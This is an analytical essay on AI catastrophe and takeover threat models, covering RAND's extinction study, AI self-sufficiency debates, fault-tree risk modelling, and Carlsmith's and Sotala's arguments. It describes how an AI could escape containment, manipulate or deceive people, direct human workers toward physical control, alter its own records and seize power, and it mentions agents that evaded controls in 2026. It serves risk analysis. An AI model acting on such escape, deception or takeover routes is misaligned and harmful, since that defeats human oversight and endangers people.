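If each person involved independently has a 1% chance of exposing a plan, a plan that needs 100 people has a 37% chance of staying secret, and one that needs 1,000 people has a chance of about 1 in 23,000. But people who see only a harmless-looking part of the plan have little reason to object. If each person's chance of exposing it is 0.01%, the plan with 1,000 people stays secret about 90% of the time. The danger of an AI using people instead of robots therefore depends a great deal on how much each task reveals about the plan. Robots, by contrast, don't raise the alarm unless somebody has designed them to.

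### Butler's red line

Butler (2025), in *Why Embodied AI Is the Red Line We Cannot Cross*, takes the opposite view to the Future of Life Institute. He starts from AI 2027, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In one of its two endings, machines exterminate people once they no longer need them. Butler finds the scenario's politics plausible, because he thinks private money already steers public policy, but he considers the robots preventable. He argues that if a superintelligent AI could move about the world, nobody could stop it from replicating. He wants an international treaty that keeps AI out of robot bodies and away from the controls of cars, ships and aircraft.

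His argument skips a step, because being able to walk across a room doesn't enable a robot to build another robot, which also takes mines, chip factories and power stations. The proposed treaty would also keep AI out of electrical grids, water systems and communications, where software can do harm without a robot body. These are reasonable things to worry about, but they don't fit the claim that embodiment is what separates human autonomy from AI control.

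### Could an AI kill everyone?

This disagreement comes partly from confusing catastrophe with extinction. A cyberattack like WannaCry, but much larger, could be a catastrophe without any robots. In May 2025 RAND published a study of whether an AI could cause human extinction.

Michael Vermeer, who also led RAND's study of hijacked robots, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove their hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes some of their conclusions.

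| Scenario | Conclusion | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction | People are too numerous and too dispersed, even for more than 12,000 warheads |
| Engineered disease | The team could not rule extinction out | Some communities would isolate themselves |
| Deliberate heating of the planet with industrial gases | A true extinction threat, though the team could not say how AI would be instrumental | Somebody would have to make the gases on an industrial scale without inspectors noticing |

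The disease scenario shows why extinction is much harder to cause than catastrophe. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Comparing those totals overstates the chance of recovery if the survivors are spread evenly, because a town of 10,000 would then have only one. But survivors could be clustered, since whole islands might escape infection and keep their communities intact. According to The Sociable, the study also warns that a much smaller population would be more likely to die out in the next disaster.

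RAND's team identified four requirements. As a fault tree, they are:

extinction = an objective to cause it AND control of key physical systems AND the ability to persuade or deceive people AND survival without human maintainers

Vermeer says the attempt fails if any of these requirements is missing. The requirement of an objective is the most doubtful. He means that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident. But an AI that changed the planet for its own purposes might kill people as a side effect, as in Linch's example of cooling the Earth for data centres. The Future of Life Institute compares this to people who build a dam over an anthill without hating ants.

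An AI could meet most of the listed requirements without robots. The disease scenario requires either human help or "generally capable robotics", according to The Sociable's account of the study. Without robots, an AI would struggle to survive once it had no human maintainers. After enough people had died, the power stations and networks it runs on would almost certainly shut down, while it would still have to find and kill the survivors.

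Vermeer concludes that people should not halt AI development over such an uncertain risk, because they would lose AI's benefits. Whether the risk justifies losing those benefits is a judgement that calculations about survivors can't settle. He also thinks someone could plausibly create an AI that met all four requirements, perhaps without meaning to.

### Conquest first

Critics of the RAND study object that conquerors seldom kill everyone. In May 1940, the Netherlands surrendered soon after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about one in every 8,000 of the country's inhabitants. An AI that gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any pace. The critics also see no reason why a highly advanced AI would use only the three methods that RAND examined.

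This is a good objection to treating the study as a measure of the whole risk. RAND tested whether an AI could kill everyone directly, and an AI that already governed people would face much less resistance. But the Dutch surrendered to an army, which then occupied the country. Fear can bring about a surrender, but an AI would still need human collaborators or machines to enforce the orders that follow.

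An AI without robots would also need people to keep it running. A post by the research group AI Impacts makes this point against the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had compared losing to a powerful AI to everybody on Earth falling dead within the same second. If that happened to a society like ours, the AI would probably doom itself too, because people run the power stations and replace broken parts. AI processors last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, much of which depends on skills that engineers learn from one another.

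AI Impacts argues that even if an AI worked out how to do all this alone, it could not be confident of success without practising, and that people would notice it practising semiconductor manufacturing much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. Enslaving or persuading the necessary workers would be hard because there are so many of them in so many countries. An AI with no long-term goals might not care about its own survival, but it would also have less reason to kill everyone.

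One reader complained that the post overstates the difficulties because its author never tried to solve them from the AI's side. An AI might, for instance, stockpile processors and run only a few at a time. That would help with the processors but not with a failing grid. A more serious gap is that the argument is about motives. A rational AI would have a reason to wait, but that offers no protection from an AI that overestimates its own skills, or from a person who uses an obedient AI and doesn't care whether the AI survives.

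### What self-sufficiency would take

The argument from dependence fails once AI no longer depends on people. Ajeya Cotra of METR proposed self-sufficiency as a milestone for forecasters in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), because she found that arguments about "artificial general intelligence" had become arguments about a vague term. Self-sufficient AI means AI systems that, together with their factories, power and robots, could maintain themselves and grow without any human labour. Her test is whether the systems could keep copying themselves indefinitely if everyone suddenly died.

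On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she describes what this would involve. At first the systems would only have to avoid powering down, which means sending robots to repair power lines and data centres. They could make room for more copies of themselves by improving their own software. Eventually that would stop helping, and they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new data centres and power plants. In the long run they would have to find substitutes for whatever ran short and protect themselves from rare events such as geomagnetic storms.

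Self-sufficiency depends on deployment as well as ability. An AI might know how to run a power plant while people still did the work. If everyone then died, it might not be able to build and place enough robots before the grid failed.

Cotra says AI systems would have to be self-sufficient before they killed the last person, or they would stop running, but they might take over the world much earlier and make people do the physical work. She thinks self-sufficient AI is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten.

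*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) gives a very different estimate. Hiroshi Yamakawa, a researcher at the University of Tokyo, listed 21 technologies that an AI would need to sustain itself, from self-repair to energy supply, and asked language models for their common-sense judgement of how hard each would be with and without human support. From these ratings, he concluded that full self-sufficiency could take more than a century at current levels of technology, though human help could shorten this considerably. Given how the ratings were produced, this is not a reliable forecast. The paper's point about bargaining is more useful. As long as AI systems need people's physical labour, people have leverage over them, and Yamakawa suggests that humanity might deliberately delay self-sufficiency to keep it.

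### Ten years or fifty

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee in the magazine *Asterisk*, sets out the best available version of the dispute. It followed an argument on Twitter. Lee is a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots for years.

| Self-sufficient AI | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | More likely than not | Not plausible |
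| Within 20 years | No figure | Under 10% |
| Median | No more than 10 years | 50 years |
| Never | No figure | 10–20% |

Lee bases his view on having seen robots spread more slowly than he expected. Six years earlier, he visited Starship, whose pavement robots deliver lunches, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The hardware already worked and needed no breakthrough. The company is far bigger now, but its robots are still not everywhere, and Lee suspects that maintenance and thin profit margins are part of the reason.

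Cotra thinks humanoids are not very useful today mainly because their AI isn't good enough. If so, better AI would quickly make existing robots more useful. Factories are already making thousands of them. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, especially the hands, which is close to Brooks's argument about touch. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the physical abilities of a person to 100 million to a billion cheap, reliable robots.

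Some arithmetic shows how much depends on when that clock starts. If a fleet doubles in size every T years, it grows from N₀ to N robots in

t = T log₂(N/N₀)

A fleet of 50,000 humanoids, about the lowest forecast for shipments in 2026, would reach 100 million after eleven doublings, which would take eleven years at one doubling a year. This is near the short end of Lee's range, so he and Cotra may roughly agree on how fast factories can grow. They disagree on whether today's humanoids count as the start of the trend. DeepMind's results, described earlier, don't settle this, since its robots misjudge their progress and struggle with light bulbs.

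Lee's other objection is that a human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot may need repairs after a few days. Durability affects the size of the fleet as much as its cost. When production is steady, the number of working robots equals the number made each year times the years each one lasts. Factories that make a million robots a year can sustain ten million if each lasts ten years, but only about 19,000 if each lasts a week. Lee accepts that reliability can make up for clumsiness. Cheap robots with poor hands could do most jobs if people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

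Lee also suspects that living tissue may have advantages that steel and plastic can't match. A cut finger heals, and nobody knows how to manufacture something that does. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, but engineers are nowhere near building an artificial bird that can land on a branch. Cotra answers that highly capable AI might skip conventional robots and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't dismiss this but thinks it could take decades. No one has good evidence about it, which is one reason Cotra is reluctant to give early self-sufficiency a low probability.

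Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers have tacit knowledge about particular machines that they have never written down. Cotra replies that either companies will train AI on this knowledge beforehand, because automating the work is profitable, or AI will become good enough at learning from textbooks and experiments to rediscover what is missing.

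Lee isn't sure that automating chip factories further would be profitable, because he expects that they have already automated most of the routine work and that the remaining people are there to fix the machines. Clara Collier, who chaired the discussion, added that industries further up the supply chain may have less incentive to automate than chipmakers do. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to automate those industries too, much as language models learned many kinds of writing at once. Tacit knowledge is a strong reason to doubt that AI could survive a sudden human extinction today, but a weaker reason to doubt gradual automation, because the people with the knowledge would still be there to teach it.

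**Directed human labour.** Cotra asked about a lesser milestone, in which an AI population depends on a thousand unskilled people who wear head cameras and receive instructions through earpieces. Lee agreed that an AI could run a society this way at least a decade before robots could replace everyone, if people put up with it. But he thought it would take tens of millions of people, because a robot might do 99% of a job in a Chilean mine and someone would still have to be in Chile for the other 1%.

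Cotra guesses that today's AI also depends on the work of tens of millions of people. If the figure is 50 million, automating 99% of the work would still leave half a million workers, and reducing that to a thousand would require automating 99.998%. An AI attempting a takeover might find a thousand willing or frightened helpers, but half a million workers in dozens of countries could strike. Nobody seems to have mapped the supply chain in enough detail to give a reliable number, and Cotra would like someone to do it.

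Both would change their minds on similar evidence. Lee would watch the number, cost and repairability of humanoids, which he calls a "canary in the coal mine". Cotra would look for better robotic hands and more automation in chipmaking, whatever kind of robot does it, and she would expect a longer wait if general-purpose robotics stagnated. The field did not stagnate in 2026, and humanoid shipments grew quickly, which gives her view some support. But most of those robots went into entertainment, research and similar uses, so the shipments are little evidence of whether a humanoid could work in a mine for ten years.

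### Robots that build robots

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project, thinks the physical world would hold a superintelligent AI back only briefly. In September 2025 he told Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a company with such an AI would buy car factories or partner with their owners, then convert the factories to make robots, much as governments converted factories in wartime. At first the company would pay millions of people to build the robots. They wouldn't need training, because the AI would watch through their phones and tell them where each part goes. The robots would then build more factories, which would make more robots.

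Kokotajlo notes that grass doubles every few weeks on sunlight and a little water, so he sees no physical law against a robot economy growing as fast. At three weeks per doubling, the eleven doublings that take eleven years in the earlier example would take about eight months. He offers this rate as an upper limit, not as a prediction for the first robots. But grass assembles itself out of air, water and soil, and nobody has built a machine that does anything similar. Kokotajlo also compares birds with planes, and draws the opposite lesson from Lee's. Planes still can't repair themselves after a century, and airlines manage without it. But airlines employ mechanics, and a self-sufficient AI would have to replace that kind of labour.

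The argument assumes superintelligence, which Kokotajlo then expected around 2029, with a 10–20% chance of a long plateau instead. Without that assumption, it gives no reason to expect a robot economy soon. Its value is in describing how an AI could first use people, openly, to get robots, whereas people and robots are often treated as alternative ways for an AI to act. This weakens the reply by AI Impacts that people would notice an AI learning to maintain itself, because they would notice but their own companies might be paying for it.

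In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra tries to describe what would come after bare self-sufficiency. She distinguishes three levels of automation by what would happen to an industry if either the people or the AI systems disappeared. Y is the industry's normal output, Yₐ is its output with AI alone, and Yₕ is its output with people alone.

| Level | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Yₐ > 0 | AI can just barely keep the work going by itself |
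| Parity | Yₐ > Yₕ | Losing the AI would hurt more than losing the people |
| Supremacy | Yₐ > Y | Removing the people would increase output |

Farming has not even reached adequacy, because tractors greatly increase the harvest but would stand idle without people. Chess has reached supremacy, because a human partner cannot improve a computer's play and only costs money.

Supremacy in AI production is the level that matters most for physical control. It covers chips, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI. Cotra argues that an AI that could do all of this better without people would also beat people at almost any physical task with a measurable result, including war. By then, every country would rely completely on an automated military, and AI systems could easily take over if they were inclined to.

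The claim about armies doesn't follow from productivity alone, because a government could keep people in charge of its weapons even if they slowed things down. Cotra presumably expects competition between countries to make that choice too hard to sustain. She also thinks that AI will soon be able to do AI research by itself, and that getting from there to AI production will mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines. Lee's experience with the lunch robots suggests that this could be the slow part.

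### Outcomes that require robots

| Outcome | Does the AI need robots? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse of power, water or hospital services | No | Network access to the machinery that runs them |
| Mass casualties from a weapon | No | People to make and deliver it, knowingly or not |
| Attack by a hijacked fleet | Yes | Robots or vehicles that people have already bought |
| Lasting control over a human population | Not necessarily | Someone or something to enforce its orders, and workers to maintain it |
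| Extinction that the AI survives | Yes, or another technology that does the same work | Self-sufficiency |
| Extinction that also ends the AI | Not in principle | A way to reach isolated survivors before its own power fails |

Whether an AI would need robots to keep control is the hardest of these questions to judge. An AI that ruled through human collaborators could lose power if they stopped obeying it. Each job taken over by a robot would reduce the number of people it depended on, so robots could make a fragile takeover permanent even if they played no part in starting it.

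## Which ingredient matters most?

The importance of an ingredient depends on how much the chance of a catastrophe would fall without it, which in turn depends on what could replace it. Robots may account for much of the risk even though some catastrophes, such as an attack on a power grid, don't require them.

Engineers answer such questions with fault trees. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large-scale example in 1975, a study of the chance of catastrophic failure at nuclear power plants, according to Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. An analyst starts with the harm, called the top event, and works back through the faults that could combine to produce it. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes of which any one is enough. If the causes are independent, their probabilities combine like this:

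AND: P = p₁p₂p₃

OR: P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

### Six conditions and some uncertain gates

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a catastrophe caused by superintelligence, meaning AI much more intelligent than people in all respects. They assume that people build a "seed" AI, which then creates ever cleverer successors. This is a far more exotic starting point than delivery robots, but the method works for either. In their tree, six conditions must all hold:

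- Self-improvement of this kind can produce a superintelligence.
- Somebody builds the seed AI.
- Containment fails, so the AI gains a decisive advantage over humanity.
- People fail to make its goals safe.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

An AND gate joins the six ingredients, so preventing any one of them would prevent this catastrophe. But if self-improvement of this kind is possible, nobody can make it impossible. An ingredient can therefore be important in the tree even if people have no power to change it.

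The lower levels of the fault tree contain many OR gates, where any one cause is enough to produce a failure. Containment can fail because the developers never tried to contain the AI or because the AI escapes. An attempt to make the goals safe can fail because of a mistake in the theory, a coding error or interference by an adversary, so correcting the theory still leaves the other two causes.

Barrett and Baum could not say whether some gates should be AND or OR. For example, developers might build safety measures into the seed AI before launch and also train it while it improves itself. If either precaution is enough on its own, the goals become unsafe only when both fail, so the gate is an AND. If the AI needs both precautions, the goals become unsafe when either fails, so the gate is an OR. Barrett and Baum label such gates "AND/OR?" and suggest giving a probability to each possibility.

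The choice between an AND gate and an OR gate can matter more than the probabilities assigned to each precaution. If two precautions each had an independent 30% chance of failing, the chance of unsafe goals would be 9% with an AND gate, which requires both to fail, and 51% with an OR gate, which requires only one to fail. Barrett and Baum put no probabilities in their fault tree because they thought doing so rigorously would take much more research.

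### An example with invented figures

Suppose a catastrophe requires a harmful aim, a means of doing harm and a failure of oversight. The aim may belong to an AI or to a person who directs one. The means can be robots, people who do the work, or networks that control vital machinery:

catastrophe = harmful aim AND (robots OR people OR networks) AND oversight failure

All the probabilities in this example are invented. A harmful aim has a probability of 0.2 and oversight failure 0.3. The chance that the AI can do enough harm is 0.1 through robots, 0.2 through people and 0.2 through networks. The chance that at least one means is available is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.424, so

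P(catastrophe) = 0.2 × 0.424 × 0.3 ≈ 2.5%

An analyst can measure a component's importance by halving its probability, setting it to zero or setting it to one, and then recalculating the total.

| Condition | Invented probability | Total if halved | Total if removed | Total if certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful aim | 0.2 | 1.3% | 0% | 12.7% |
| Robots | 0.1 | 2.4% | 2.2% | 6.0% |
| People | 0.2 | 2.1% | 1.7% | 6.0% |
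| Networks | 0.2 | 2.1% | 1.7% | 6.0% |
| Oversight failure | 0.3 | 1.3% | 0% | 8.5% |

Removing robots altogether cuts the total by only 15%, because the AI can still act through people or networks. Halving the chance of oversight failure halves the total.

Part of this ranking holds whatever the probabilities are. A minimal cut set is a combination of faults that is just enough to cause the top event. This tree has three, one for each means. All three include a harmful aim and failed oversight, but only one includes robots, so removing robots can never help more than making oversight perfect.

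How much less robots matter than the other ingredients depends on the figures. If the probability for robots rose from 0.1 to 0.5 and everything else stayed the same, the total would be 4.1%, and removing robots would cut it by 47%. Robots would also matter more if people and networks became much harder to exploit, since robots would then be the easiest means left.

The answer also depends on the choice of top event. An AI that wanted to survive human extinction would need robots or something that did the same work, so people and networks would no longer be alternatives to robots. With the same invented figures, the total probability would be 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.6%, and removing robots would reduce it to zero.

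The ranking also changes if harm can start by accident, as with the queue of parcel robots outside the hospital, which nobody intended. If a malfunction with a probability of 0.1 can start the harm as readily as a harmful aim, the total probability rises to 3.6%, and it would still be 1.3% if every harmful aim were removed. Oversight failure is then the only condition that appears in every minimal cut set.

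The example treats oversight as a single event, although people can intervene both before and after they lose control. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a bow-tie diagram, which has a critical event in the middle, a fault tree leading up to it on the left, and an event tree on the right. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines an event tree as a map of the possible outcomes of one initial event.

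When the critical event is people losing control of a powerful AI agent, the barriers on the left include limits on computing power and tests for unusual behaviour, and those on the right include incident response and an internationally coordinated shutdown. An emergency response that worked half the time would halve the 2.5% in the example, even if it did nothing to prevent the loss of control. Hugging Face's staff provided such a barrier in July 2026 when they shut out agents that OpenAI had failed to stop.

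### One hurried project in ten

So far the example has assumed that the conditions are independent. Jackson and colleagues, whose paper draws on a workshop of 22 experts, say that most current AI risk models make this assumption and that it is "rarely justified". For instance, an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. But modelling these connections is laborious, because the number of pairs that might be correlated rises from ten with five parameters to 45 with ten.

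In a second invented example, a catastrophe requires three conditions in the same AI project: an unintended aim, overly broad permissions and failed oversight. Each condition has an average probability of 0.17 across all projects. If they are independent, the chance of all three is 0.17³, or about 0.5%.

Now suppose that one project in ten is in a hurry. Its staff cut short the tests, give the AI whatever access it asks for and leave the alerts until Monday, so each condition has a probability of 0.8. In the other nine projects, each has a probability of 0.1. The averages have not changed, because 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17. But the chance of all three is now

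0.1 × 0.8³ + 0.9 × 0.1³ ≈ 5.2%

That is more than ten times as high, and nobody could detect the difference by studying each condition separately. About 98% of the risk comes from the hurried project. Halving the chance of oversight failure in the nine careful projects would lower the risk only from 5.21% to 5.17%, while making the hurried project as careful as the rest would lower it to 0.1%.

In this example, haste matters more than any of the three ingredients it worsens. The example also shows how an industry's average safety standard could improve while the risk hardly changed. No one seems to have measured whether real AI projects differ this much, so the size of the effect is unknown.

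### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to put real estimates into such a structure is Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith considers AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they have strategic awareness, meaning they understand fairly accurately what gaining power over people would allow them to do. His top event is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, by 2070.

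Each of his probabilities assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
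| Some systems in use seek power and together cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but left the report's figures for the premises unchanged.

Making each premise certain in turn is more informative than halving it, because halving any premise halves the total. If safe versions were definitely much harder to build, the total would rise to 12.8%, as it would if trillion-dollar damage were sure to grow into a permanent loss of power. If the final premise were certain, the total would rise only to 5.4%. Research into how hard it is to build safe systems, or into whether people would recover from a first disaster, could therefore raise the estimate much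 more than a debate about what counts as existential.

Carlsmith's running total after the fourth premise implies a 14% chance of damage above $1 trillion, which he compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas. That is closer to the kind of catastrophe most of these threat models describe, and on his figures it is nearly three times as likely as the existential one.

His reasons for some figures are stronger than for others. The 80% for incentives allows for companies doing most work with narrow, specialised programs that don't plan. This looks less likely in 2026, when companies sell agents largely on their ability to plan. He kept the third premise at 40% partly because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before anyone used a system, and expected companies to have reasons not to release a system they were unsure of. The tests in the summer of 2026 did reveal problems, but they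 also caused some of the harm.

Carlsmith doesn't give robots their own premise or figure. If robots make it easier for an AI to take power, they affect the fourth and fifth premises.

### Does multiplying understate the risk?

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities does not require the premises to be independent, because P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) always holds. In principle, the conditional probability already includes any correlation, but it is hard to estimate. Carlsmith discusses three ways a long chain of premises can mislead, a problem Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple stage fallacy.

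When people estimate the probability of the fifth premise, they should assume that the earlier premises have come true, so companies have already released dangerous systems and ignored the warnings. People may find that world hard to imagine. If they picture today's world instead, their estimate will probably be too low.

People estimating the probability of each step may be reluctant to call any step nearly certain. Ten steps at 95% each give a combined probability of about 60%, while ten at 99% give about 90%. Someone who avoids saying 99% because it sounds overconfident will get a lower estimate just by dividing the argument into more steps.

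Finally, the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore considers his figure a lower bound for this type of catastrophe, and he would add perhaps one or two percentage points for the routes he left out.

He replies that a short argument can mislead too, because some events require many conditions and a short argument can hide them. He also restated the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits that this is a weak check, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises and tried to keep all the versions consistent.

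The instability of the figures is a bigger problem than the multiplication. When Carlsmith tried low and high estimates for each premise, the overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. A range that wide is some reason for concern about the risk, but it can't support a precise ranking of the premises.

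### Many separate routes

A chain of premises describes one route to disaster, and there may be many. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives Carlsmith's model as an example of the conjunctive type, in which a disaster requires every condition and so can't be more likely than the least likely one. Its example of the disjunctive type is an argument by the researcher Nate Soares. In that type, any one condition is enough, so the disaster is at least as likely as the most likely condition. The entry adds that both types are simplifications, since a disaster might follow from two conditions together or from a third alone.

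Kaj Sotala developed the case for separate routes in a book chapter. In his blog summary, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala (2018) objected that most discussion followed a single story, in which a laboratory builds an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Critics can easily reply that each detail of such a specific story is unlikely. Sotala broke the story into parts and listed alternatives for each.

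He argued that an AI doesn't have to be superintelligent to cause a catastrophe. It needs only what he called crucial capabilities, such as skill in biological warfare, cyberwarfare or manipulating people. How capable it must be depends on the defences it faces and what it can already access. For example, a person of ordinary intelligence with authority over a nuclear arsenal could start a world war.

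An AI could also escape by manipulating someone or exploiting a technical weakness. Its owners could release it to make money or commit a crime, or because they trusted it, believed that confining it was wrong, or were desperate. It might even be in charge while officially confined. Sotala suggested that a company's managers might not risk their jobs by ignoring an AI adviser that had never been wrong.

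Most of these ways for an AI to get free begin with a human decision. Better containment would help prevent an escape, but it would not stop an owner from releasing the AI. This supports ranking human recklessness high, although some of the owners Sotala describes are sincere or mistaken.

He also questioned whether a dangerous AI would wait until it was sure to win. If several AI systems were preparing to seize power, each might act early, even with a poor chance of success, for fear that another would act first. A failed attempt could still kill millions. Sotala therefore set a threshold lower than world domination. He called it a major strategic advantage, meaning enough power to threaten a catastrophe that kills ten million or more people.

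The more closely the routes are related, the less each extra one adds to the total risk. Ten independent routes with a 1% chance each would give a total of 9.6%, and closing one would cut it only to 8.6%. But if all ten were open only in the same circumstances, the total would still be 1%. A shared cause makes it more likely that all the conditions behind an AND gate will hold, but it makes the alternatives behind an OR gate overlap, which lowers the total. Sotala (2016) notes in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* that his routes to a decisive advantage are not mutually exclusive.

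His list gives good reason to doubt any safeguard that blocks only one route, but it doesn't show that the total probability is high, because he gives no probabilities. The most useful safeguard would act on something that many routes share, which a fault tree can help identify.

### Capability without agency

Two of the three properties in Carlsmith's first premise, planning and strategic awareness, concern agency. Some writers argue that a catastrophe requires a highly capable AI, but that the AI doesn't need agency because people can supply it.

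O’Connell, Ishan and colleagues, a group at the AI Safety Camp, an online research programme, describe this as a man-machine system. One or more people work steadily with one or more AI systems towards a goal, such as a company's profits or a state's power. The people provide the goal, the plan and the understanding of the world. The AI provides superhuman skill at, say, hacking or military strategy. In a fault tree, agency becomes

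agency = the AI plans OR people plan

The Stuxnet worm is a modest example from before the current generation of AI. Its strategy came entirely from the people who built it.

The group also describes accidents in which the AI is neither misaligned nor out of control. For example, an AI-run hacking attack might destroy far more of the world's networks than the attackers intended, and the services that depend on them would collapse.

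This is a strong argument that an AI's agency isn't a necessary condition, but agency can still matter. A person who has to direct every step limits how fast the system can act and how many targets it can attack at once, as pilots do with drones. Agency removes this limit, so it is a contributing factor and probably a large one.

O'Connell and colleagues expect that as the AI improves, its owners will rely on it more and more until they are figureheads, which the group calls "takeover from within". They also claim that nearly every future with advanced AI leads to a single dominant system. This claim assumes that AI systems can increase their intelligence without limit and at different speeds, and the group has little evidence for it beyond an analogy with humans displacing other species.

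The argument was more urgent when AI had impressive skills but could hardly plan, because it implied that danger might come years before agents did. Agents have since planned and carried out real break-ins, so the argument is now mainly a reminder that making AI less autonomous would not prevent misuse.

### Five candidates for first place

Few authors rank the ingredients explicitly, so the rankings in the table below are based on what each author treats as central or wants to change first. The last column uses the two invented examples to show how a model's structure affects the ranking. It does not measure real risk.

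| Ingredient | Who stresses it most | Grounds | Effect in the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims | Carlsmith, Linch | An AI with harmful aims works against people who try to stop it | Halving harmful aims cuts the risk by 50% |
| Permissions | Stix and colleagues | People can limit them now, whatever causes the failure | Halving all three means at once cuts it by 46% |
| Oversight | Analysts who use STPA | Accidents can happen without any broken part when control is inadequate | Halving oversight failure cuts it by 50% |
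| Robots | Butler | A superintelligent AI with bodies could replicate, and nobody could stop it | Removing robots cuts it by 15% |
| Human recklessness | Marcus | One powerful, careless owner can make the other ingredients dangerous | Making the hurried project careful cuts it by 98% |

Carlsmith gives the best reason for ranking aims first. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, he writes, but it isn't trying to spread. An AI that sought power would try to defeat the clean-up, so a harmful aim also makes oversight more likely to fail. If such an aim raised the chance of oversight failure from 0.3 to 0.6, the total in the first example would double to 5.1%. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face showed an interest in altering their own records, which is some evidence for this connection.

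But aims are also the hardest ingredient to observe, and many catastrophes could happen without a harmful aim. Both points favour oversight and permissions. Permissions do better in the table than robots because a limit on what the AI may do can cover robots, people and networks together, while a ban on robot bodies still lets the AI act through people and networks. This advantage holds only if software or hardware outside the AI enforces the limit.

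In a catastrophe short of extinction, weak oversight is arguably the most important ingredient within a single system, because it matters no matter whether an accident, a criminal or the AI starts the harm. Human recklessness could be even more important if a few careless organisations account for most of the danger. If humans go extinct and the AI survives, the AI's aims and self-sufficiency matter more, and robots rank near the top.

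Jackson and colleagues argue that a ranking can be more trustworthy than the figures behind it. Two models may give very different estimates of the expected damage and still rank the same safeguard higher, which is often all a decision requires. They recommend building several models with different assumptions and checking which results the models have in common. They also warn that nobody can test these models against past catastrophes of the kind they describe, and that many of the models probably underestimate the total damage because they cover only some of the possible scenarios.

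Agreement between the models is weaker evidence if they have a common origin. Barrett and Baum, Carlsmith, and Sotala all draw on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, even where they depart from it, so their models could contain the same mistake. Carlsmith adds that the people he talks to most about the subject are heavily selected for being worried about it. A fault tree by roboticists or accident investigators who had never read Bostrom would test the ranking better than another one from the same group of researchers.

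## What do critics object to in these threat models?

Many people outside that group of researchers doubt the whole approach as well as the ranking. Brooks's doubts about robot hands and RAND's doubts about extinction each concern a single ingredient. Other critics think that people are bad at judging elaborate scenarios, that technology spreads too slowly for the scenarios to come true, or that the warnings benefit the companies they seem to be directed against.

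Such criticism is common in newspapers and interviews but rare in academic journals. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tried to correct this by rewriting three popular arguments as numbered premises and testing each one. Their review covers only extinction risk, and it isn't neutral. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI. But readers can check the reasoning because the review lists each premise separately.

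### Details that make a story convincing

The story of the parcel robots outside the hospital is easier to picture than "a software fault hurts people", although the second description covers the whole story and thousands of others. An event A together with an event B can never be more probable than B alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed how readily people break this rule and called the error the conjunction fallacy. They described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, 85% chose the second answer.

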